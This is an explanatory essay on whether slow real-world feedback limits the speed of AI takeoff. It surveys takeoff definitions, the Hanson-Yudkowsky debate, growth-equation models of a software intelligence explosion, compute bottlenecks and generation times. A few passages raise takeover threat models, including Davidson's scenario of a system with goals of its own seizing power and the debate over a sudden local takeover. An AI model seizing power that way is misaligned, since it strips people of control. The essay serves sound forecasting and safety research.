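# Whether the difficulty of real-world problems limits the speed of AI takeoff

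## What is AI takeoff, and what could limit its speed?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by how long that transition takes. The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that outclassed every living mathematician and programmer but could not run a hospital or judge how a negotiation was going would not be a superintelligence under this definition.

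Speed is separate from timing, since a takeoff that begins next year could last fifty years. It is also separate from smoothness. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that very rapid progress can follow a predictable curve, while slow progress can come in surprising jumps. People argue about speed because it affects how much anyone could do about the dangers. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a long attempt to model takeoff speed, notes that a faster takeoff leaves less time for warnings and for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A faster takeoff also makes it more likely that whoever leads at the start ends up far ahead of everyone else.

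### Two yardsticks, two verdicts

Bostrom measures the speed of a takeoff by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and did not rule out a slow one.

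The length of a takeoff is hard to measure because people disagree about when it starts. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both end points "very slippery". She notes that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) within a year or two tend to use the term for a weaker system than others do. Counting from a weaker system makes the takeoff look longer, even if everyone expects the same events.

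In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth instead. As Davidson quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while world output has recently grown by about 3% a year. The quickest doubling in Davidson's historical table took about fifteen years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth on record. Growth has rarely sped up abruptly enough to fail a test like this. AI Impacts, a research group that studies precedents for AI progress, looked for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by that standard.

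The two measures can classify the same events differently. Imagine that in March 2030 a company's AI matches good human experts across the board, spends a week improving its own software, and ends the week far better than the best people at nearly everything. By Bostrom's measure, this is a fast takeoff. But the world still has the same power stations, chip factories, ports and courts as it did a week earlier. Regulators take two years to allow the system into medicine and banking, and someone has to build factories before they can produce robots. World output grows a little faster than usual until 2033, then by about 19% a year from 2034 to 2037, which doubles it. Output doesn't double within a single year until 2045, so by Christiano's measure the takeoff is slow.

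Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the climb in AI's abilities, from impact takeoff, the resulting change in the world. In his growth model, if the supply of thinking grows without limit while machines, buildings and technology stay fixed, output rises only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Impact can also be more sudden than the climb in ability. Rules might keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with goals of its own seizes power, in which case the impact would arrive all at once even if the system's abilities had grown gradually. Davidson also warns that economic statistics lag, and that dangerous abilities could exist long before they affect output. Since takeoff proper is the climb in ability, slow economic growth is poor evidence that takeoff is slow.

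### Three things that could be limited

Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from confusing three things that the difficulty of real-world problems could limit. The first is AI's skill at AI research, meaning designing training methods, writing code and choosing which experiments to run. The second is its skill at other real-world work, such as treating patients, running a company or planning a campaign. The third is its effect on the world, which depends on factories, laws and customers as well as on skill.

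Drug trials last for years, which directly limits how fast AI can affect health, since patients will not get most drugs before the trials end. Trials could also somewhat slow an AI system's progress in medicine, if it has to see their results to get better at designing drugs. They have almost no bearing on its skill at AI research, because nobody needs a clinical trial to test a new way of training a model. Someone who argues that takeoff will be slow because trials take years is right about AI's effects, but this doesn't support a conclusion about its intelligence. Conversely, rapid improvement at programming supports a forecast about AI research, but on its own is weak evidence that the same system could run a government ministry.

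Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found a similar confusion in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Much of the apparent disagreement arose because some forecasters were predicting technical capability, others deployment, and others the transformation of society. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI today hold a similar combination of views, expecting AGI very soon but a transformed world much later.

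But Sarma and colleagues also report that people who use the same definition and have the same information still disagree substantially, even when they are colleagues with similar training.

### The debate from 1965 to 2018

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (passage reproduced at organism.earth).

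Good's date was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument is weaker in its premise, which assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything and leaves open how hard it is to reach that breadth. Good also did not say how long each round of redesign takes or whether improvements get harder to find, questions that later growth models try to answer.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011 ("foom" is their word for a very rapid takeoff). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, then gave a similar real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team built a working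 hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

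Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzee and human brains have almost exactly the same areas, and the two lines split only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery. Yet humans do better in every branch of science. On this reading, a modest change in architecture explains the difference, and Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that AI was perhaps ten major insights short. Hanson thought a mind's content mattered more than its architecture. In his view, a mind is powerful for the same reason New York is, because it contains so much, and a desert city with a better street plan would not draw many New Yorkers away. He thought the chance of a sudden local takeover was small but worth someone's attention.

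If an AI's ability depends mostly on content, meaning what it knows, and it has to gather that content from the world piece by piece, takeoff can go no faster than it can do so. But if ability depends mostly on architecture, an AI that finds a better architecture can pull ahead with the same content. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is good evidence that architecture mattered that much once. As Hanson argued, it is much weaker evidence that more gains of that size are possible.

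In his 2014 book, as the guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes it, Bostrom says that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). He expected the effort to rise sharply once a system did most of the work of improving itself, and he expected recalcitrance, if anything, to fall. The guide also records an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought would not speed up progress much, because progress would soon be limited by slower processes. In Bostrom's terms, Kelly expects recalcitrance to rise at the point where a fast takeoff would require it to stay low.

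*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that by 2018 Christiano had taken over the case for gradual takeoff from Hanson, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. Christiano's main reason was that people usually build a worse version of a machine before they build the good one, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a lot. He expected big effects before superintelligence, but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

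### How AI systems acquire skills

The dispute is now about learning, so it helps to distinguish a learning algorithm from a trained model. Developers train an AI rather than writing its skills by hand. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, run an example through it, measure how wrong the output is, adjust the numbers to shrink the error slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. This procedure is the learning algorithm. The resulting network, with its numbers set, is the trained model, which is what people use. The difference is like the one between how quickly a student learns and what the student knows. A model that picks up some chemistry gets better at chemistry, while a better learning algorithm could produce models that are better at chemistry, law and chess from the same training data.

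All of this uses compute, the field's word for computing power. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines "effective compute" in its summary of Davidson's framework as software multiplied by physical compute, so one arithmetic operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Better software can therefore improve AI even if the number of chips stays the same.

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in text, most of it written by people. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and gets a score, and the training procedure then makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. Scores are easy to produce for checkable tasks, which are those whose results a person or a program can judge quickly, cheaply and reliably. For example, a computer can run the tests on a piece of code in seconds and repeat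 them a million times. Advice to a company's founder is much harder to score, because the outcome takes years to arrive, is expensive to observe, and may owe more to luck than to the advice.

How much this matters depends on two properties of the learner. Transfer is how much training on one kind of task improves performance on another. For example, practicing mathematical proofs might make a model better at finding loopholes in a contract. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, but a program that would crash a million times before it learned would have to be trained in a simulator instead of on public roads.

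### The two theses at full strength

Proponents of the best version of the gradual thesis accept that AI will become superhuman at proofs and programs, and that this may happen soon. But superintelligence covers nearly every field, and in many fields the only full test of an idea is to try it among patients, voters, soils or rival firms, with too many interacting parts to simulate. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* contains an early form of this argument, that a takeoff might last years or decades if the AI relies on real-world feedback, which has to play out in real time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a related objection to Bostrom's shortest timescale, that scientific and engineering projects do not run in hours or days. A more intelligent system can choose better experiments, but a five-year trial still takes five years. Once AI has learned what it can from quick tasks,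 more and more of what remains can be learned only from slow ones. This is still compatible with rapid change. In the slow view that Cotra describes, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate and the world becomes unrecognizable within years, but the feedback loop has to include the physical industry that makes and powers the chips.

The best version of the fast thesis is that AI can surpass the people who run complex institutions, such as hospitals and governments, without much practice at running them. AI research happens largely on computers, and many of its results come back quickly. Once AI can do that research as well as the best people, huge numbers of copies can search for better learning algorithms, which help with everything. A system that learned from one drug trial what human researchers learn from fifty would still have to wait for trials, but it would need far fewer of them. In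 *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that automated research could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into less than a year, multiplying effective compute at least 100,000-fold. He considers several possible obstacles, including scarce compute for experiments and ideas that get harder to find, and judges that none would definitively slow things down.

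Both sides can accept that AI improves quickly on checkable tasks and that real-world feedback is slow. They disagree about how much of that feedback a system needs. If skills transfer well from checkable tasks, or if sample efficiency rises far enough, it may need very little. The case for a fast takeoff also requires AI research to be about as checkable as programming. This is far from obvious, since an idea that works in a small, cheap experiment can fail in a large, expensive one.

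## When would AI that improves AI keep accelerating?

When AI does AI research, each improvement adds research capacity but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is. The second effect also appears in other fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping progress at the same rate in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware has taken more and more research labor. Most models of a software intelligence explosion capture both effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in ordinary economies.

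### Jones's equation with AI doing the research

In a common notation, the equation is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software. One simple measure is how little compute the software needs to reach a given level of ability, so software that needs half as much is twice as good. The left side is how fast $A$ improves, $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the units.

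The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) is there because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by about 74% instead of 100%. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

$$\text{growth rate} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

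If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as good, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate. So when people do the research, growth slows unless companies keep hiring.

Now suppose AI does all of the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. Replacing $R$ with $A$ makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently, if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are above 1.

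Better software might produce smarter AI researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues get the same condition in that case, but only by assuming that a gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in headcount, which they admit is questionable.

Two cases with $\lambda$ at 0.8 show how much depends on $\beta$:

| | $\beta$ = 0.5 | $\beta$ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, $r$ | 1.6 | 0.8 |
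| Growth rate once AI is ten times better | about 2 times the starting rate | about 0.63 times the starting rate |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 81% | 115% |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain), if the first takes six months | 28 months | 10 years |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 32 months. No real system could do that, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a fixed set of chips, and $r$ has to fall as software approaches that limit. With $\beta$ at 1.0, progress slows but does not stop, and a thousandfold gain in ten years is still enormous. People often call this outcome a fizzle, which is misleading when $r$ is only a little below 1.

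We can estimate $r$ before AI takes over research. While software and research effort both grow steadily, the two effects in the equation must cancel, so $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software. Therefore, $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, $r$ is 2.

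### What past progress implies about r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published influential estimates of $r$ in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They put most weight on image recognition, where an analysis by the research group Epoch AI gave a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for how little data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson got about 4 by comparing a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the programming workforce.

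They then raised the figure, perhaps by a factor of two, to account for gains that come after a model's main training, such as better prompting and tools. They thought new abilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly add another factor of two, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, they cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because all of the historical progress happened while researchers' compute was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. The final range extends well below and well above the threshold, and it depends as much on judgment as on data.

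If the first doubling after full automation takes one month, then even at the low end, with $r$ at 0.7, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this might be roughly today's yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined. If $r$ were 3, the next doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and then about a week.

Chan and colleagues cite more recent central estimates of $r$, from 1.2 to 1.9, for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below 1. They calculate that if $r$ stayed this high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. That calculation uses an average $\lambda$ of 1.40, which is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if they never duplicated each other's work and became more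 productive as their numbers grew. With the same $r$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.8, the tenfold speed-up would take about 28 months. The value of $\lambda$ matters less for whether progress accelerates than for how soon anyone would notice.

### How large and quick an explosion might be

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the equation into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with thirty equally able copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The result depends mainly on three uncertain numbers:

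- the initial jump in the pace of software progress, between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8
- $r$, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the room left for improvement before software reaches a ceiling, between 6 and 16 factors of ten

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They thought fitting thirty years of progress into one would require a major change in how AI works. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software.

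These results depend heavily on the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so an eightfold jump in software progress gives four years of AI progress in a year even if $r$ is exactly 1. At the median settings, the feedback loop adds less than one might expect, because in the simulation $r$ falls a little with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, it drops below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times better than it was at the start. After that, progress is still very fast but slowing down.

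The evidence for the initial jump is thin. One source is a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct estimates of how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold and averaged 5-fold. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up, the combined figure was 14-fold. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

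### Why a shortage of experiments could stop it

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. For example, a bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a tenth baker. Inputs are substitutes when plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. AI research needs both thinking and compute for experiments, since researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works. If thinking and compute are complements, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed set of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

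The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and 1 marks the boundary between complements and substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI that can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition, that $r$ is above 1. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI, which nobody has observed.

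Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well within the range where an explosion is possible.

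But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than compute as such. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments this way, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean perfect complements and no explosion.

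Neither figure deserves much confidence. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a nearly opposite estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The more optimistic figure also drops from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the boundary, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

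Which of the two versions is right depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought cites some evidence that they can: OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes evidence against this, from researchers who retrained older kinds of language model with and without individual innovations. Efficiency rose about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so a researcher limited to small runs could easily have overlooked it.

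### Cutting r for limited compute

Forethought's simulation uses an intermediate case, an elasticity of exactly 1, in which more thinking always helps but by less than $r$ alone would suggest. When compute is fixed, the effective return is $r$ multiplied by the weight of labor in research. In a competitive market that weight should equal labor's share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, an $r$ of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. On this argument, $r$ as usually measured has to exceed 3 for AI that improves AI to keep accelerating progress, and few published estimates are that high.

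Davidson and Houlden also adjust for limited compute, but their median is still 1.2 because they make an opposing adjustment for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. So the disagreement is partly about how much more a smarter researcher can learn from the same experiment. Smarter researchers would get more from a fixed amount of compute by catching errors before a run starts, stopping it once the result is clear and choosing better ideas to test, but nobody has good data on how much more.

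*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models AI progress as driven mainly by compute. In this model, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of AI's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate) by 45% to 50%. This result follows from the assumption that software progress comes mostly from experiments, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

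More analysis of past data is unlikely to settle the matter, because chips, researchers and software all grew together and it is very hard to separate their effects. Experiments could do it, at least in part. Researchers have proposed these:

- Give research teams compute budgets chosen at random, then compare how much each team improves the software. This would show fairly directly how well thought can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomized trials for the purpose.
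- Develop new training methods in small runs and check how many of the gains survive in large ones.
- Train models with new algorithms on old data, and with old algorithms on new data. If most software progress turns out to be better data, an explosion becomes less likely, though AI can also write, filter and check data.

The full-scale tests need as much compute as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could run them. Even after a well-run trial with human teams, researchers would have to extrapolate a long way, since no company can hire a million people to see what they do with one data center. Some of the gaps in the evidence would be easier to fill. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They could find no data on the last of these.

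### Why more copies may not be enough

The models so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers add up to a great one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, thinks this is implausible. He points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

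Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with a range of research tasks, all of which have to be done. He defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can perform. The tasks are complements, so progress on some can't fully make up for neglect of others.

A software intelligence explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips must be split among them and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of $r$, and both values must be above 1.

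To estimate the return on efficiency research, Tadepalli combines several estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, and divides the result by the growth in staff at leading AI companies. The return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling in efficiency needed for progress to sustain itself.

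Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to extra compute, he estimates a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

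He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and in another 37% only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for noisy historical data. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

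The return of 1.07 also depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only people, while Cunningham and colleagues would average the growth of all inputs, weighted by spending. If compute makes up two thirds of spending and grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate they cite for AI chips, the same efficiency data give a return of about 0.85. This figure doesn't include any further reduction for holding the chips fixed.

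The capability figure has a different weakness because it measures difficulty only by how long a task takes. METR timed skilled people on a suite of software and research tasks, but choosing a research direction that will look right in two years differs from fixing a bug in more than length. If the tasks left to people are the ones with no clear test of success, AI with a longer time horizon may automate much less than 60% of them. Tadepalli himself notes that the model also omits experiment compute, counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain, and never has AI take over research completely.

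Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it has been rising lately. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

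### What the equations leave out

These models leave out almost all slow feedback from outside the computer. That simplification is fair for estimating only how quickly AI can improve the efficiency of its own training, but not for a field such as biology, where Chan and colleagues think advances might have to rely on slower and noisier feedback. Even in AI research, a training run can take three months or more, and the time each round takes can slow progress whatever the value of $r$.

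An $r$ below 1 for software also doesn't rule out acceleration by other routes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that companies that learn from each other can form a self-amplifying group even if none of them would be self-amplifying alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other sectors and lets higher economic output fund more research. In one of its simulations, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth goes to infinity within six years. But this wider feedback depends on physical industry, so it would be slower than feedback within software alone.

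Within software research, progress could also be faster on tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues model two processes that use compute, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the compute, reducing the improvable one's use to zero only halves the total. Growth therefore speeds up, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

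Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow skill, at AI research, from broad skill, at other work. Only narrow skill appears in their condition for software progress to accelerate. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency improves AI's skill at AI research by the same amount, but improves its skill at running a hospital by only half as much as the previous doubling did. Software efficiency could keep doubling faster and faster, yet AI's total gain at running hospitals would never exceed twice the gain from the first doubling. They think something like this could happen if data for the broad skills is scarce. They also think progress on narrow tasks could eventually spill over into other tasks, but their equations don't determine how much.

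## How much does slow feedback hold a self-improving process back?

AI software improves in rounds. An AI system helps to design a successor, which developers must train and test before it can join the research. The time from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build is the generation time. The equation in the previous section leaves out this delay by treating improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth models have neglected generation time, and that it largely determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

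### Two kinds of explosive growth

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the equation for software quality $A$ reduces to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

where $k$ is a constant and $p$ is $1+\lambda-\beta$ in the earlier notation. If $p$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, meaning that $A$ rises by the same percentage every year. If $p$ is above 1, which happens exactly when $r$ is above 1, the curve turns vertical at a finite date, and $A$ passes every level before then, however high. Ord calls this singular growth. Real software would hit a limit first, but the curve could still fit a large part of the climb.

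In this equation, all growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice to use powers of $A$. Suppose the speed of improvement is some other function, $f(A)$, that always stays positive. Climbing a small step $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, since time is distance divided by speed. Adding up the steps from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

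$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite, growth is singular. If it is infinite, $A$ keeps rising forever but is finite on every date.

If $f(A) = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so $A$ becomes infinite after one unit of time. If $f(A) = A \log A$, the integral up to any level grows like $\log(\log A)$, which is very slow but without bound, so the full integral is infinite and there is no singularity. The solution is $A_0^{e^t}$, an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, $A$ reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and $10^{20}$ after three.

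Growth like this could arise if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. Ord concedes that the conditions are narrow, since raising the logarithm to the power of 1.01 makes growth singular again and modest diminishing returns could push it below exponential. But growth that is faster than exponential without being singular becomes much more likely once improvement comes in rounds.

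### Why singular growth needs ever shorter rounds

If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so $A$ is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. The function $A^2$ makes $A$ infinite in finite time in the continuous equation, but with rounds of fixed length it gives only doubly exponential growth.

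For $A$ to reach infinity, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The gains can get smaller from round to round, as long as they add up without limit.

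So the length of the rounds matters far more than the gain in each. In one of Ord's examples, the $n$th round takes $1/n$ units of time and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, yet growth never becomes singular. In another, the $n$th round adds only $1/n$ to $A$, but growth becomes singular because the rounds shorten slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published a simple model of such an explosion in 1985. If computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work for the next doubling, that doubling takes one year, the one after it takes six months, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the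 machines that print advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops kept improving the rest.

Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most significant slow step in AI research, and they see two possible ways around them. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and more efficient methods can reach the same ability with less training. But they found no direct evidence on how much slow steps currently limit progress, and it is unclear how much either workaround can help.

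### What a two-month test does

Suppose the first round takes six months of thinking followed by a two-month test, and each new system thinks twice as fast as the last. Thinking time falls to 3 months, then 1.5, and so on, while the test still takes two months. The rounds therefore last 8, 5, 3.5 and 2.75 months, approaching two months. The first ten rounds take about 32 months, whereas infinitely many would fit into a year if there were no test.

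Progress can still be very fast. If each round doubles the quality of the software, those ten rounds improve it about a thousandfold. After that, there are almost six rounds a year, so the software improves about 64-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the original pace of one round every eight months.

The gains per round could also grow. If the first round doubles quality, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight and so on, five rounds give a 33,000-fold improvement in less than 22 months. A test of fixed length limits how often AI can improve, but not how much it improves each time. Anyone who expects slow tests to make takeoff gradual also has to explain why a large change between tests is impossible.

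Ord thinks it plausible that each round brings a roughly constant percentage gain. AI progress would then start out exponential at the pace of human research, accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, and settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. It would level off as the software approached its limits. He stresses that this could be dangerous even without a singularity. If automation only made AI research ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

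### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Suppose a measure of AI ability, $A$, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the usual equation, this could be the start of singular growth. It could also be the start of growth whose monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, in which case $A$ grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, where $t$ is in months, and never becomes infinite. Any finite record is consistent with both kinds of growth, because whether the integral is finite depends on how $f(A)$ behaves at levels that no system has reached.

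Measured values of $r$ above 1 are still some evidence that growth will keep accelerating. Ord wants people to consider them alongside how $r$ is changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. People more often quote doubling times, but these can mislead because they can fall towards zero when each round delivers more and more, even if the rounds get no shorter. Growth cannot be singular in that case.

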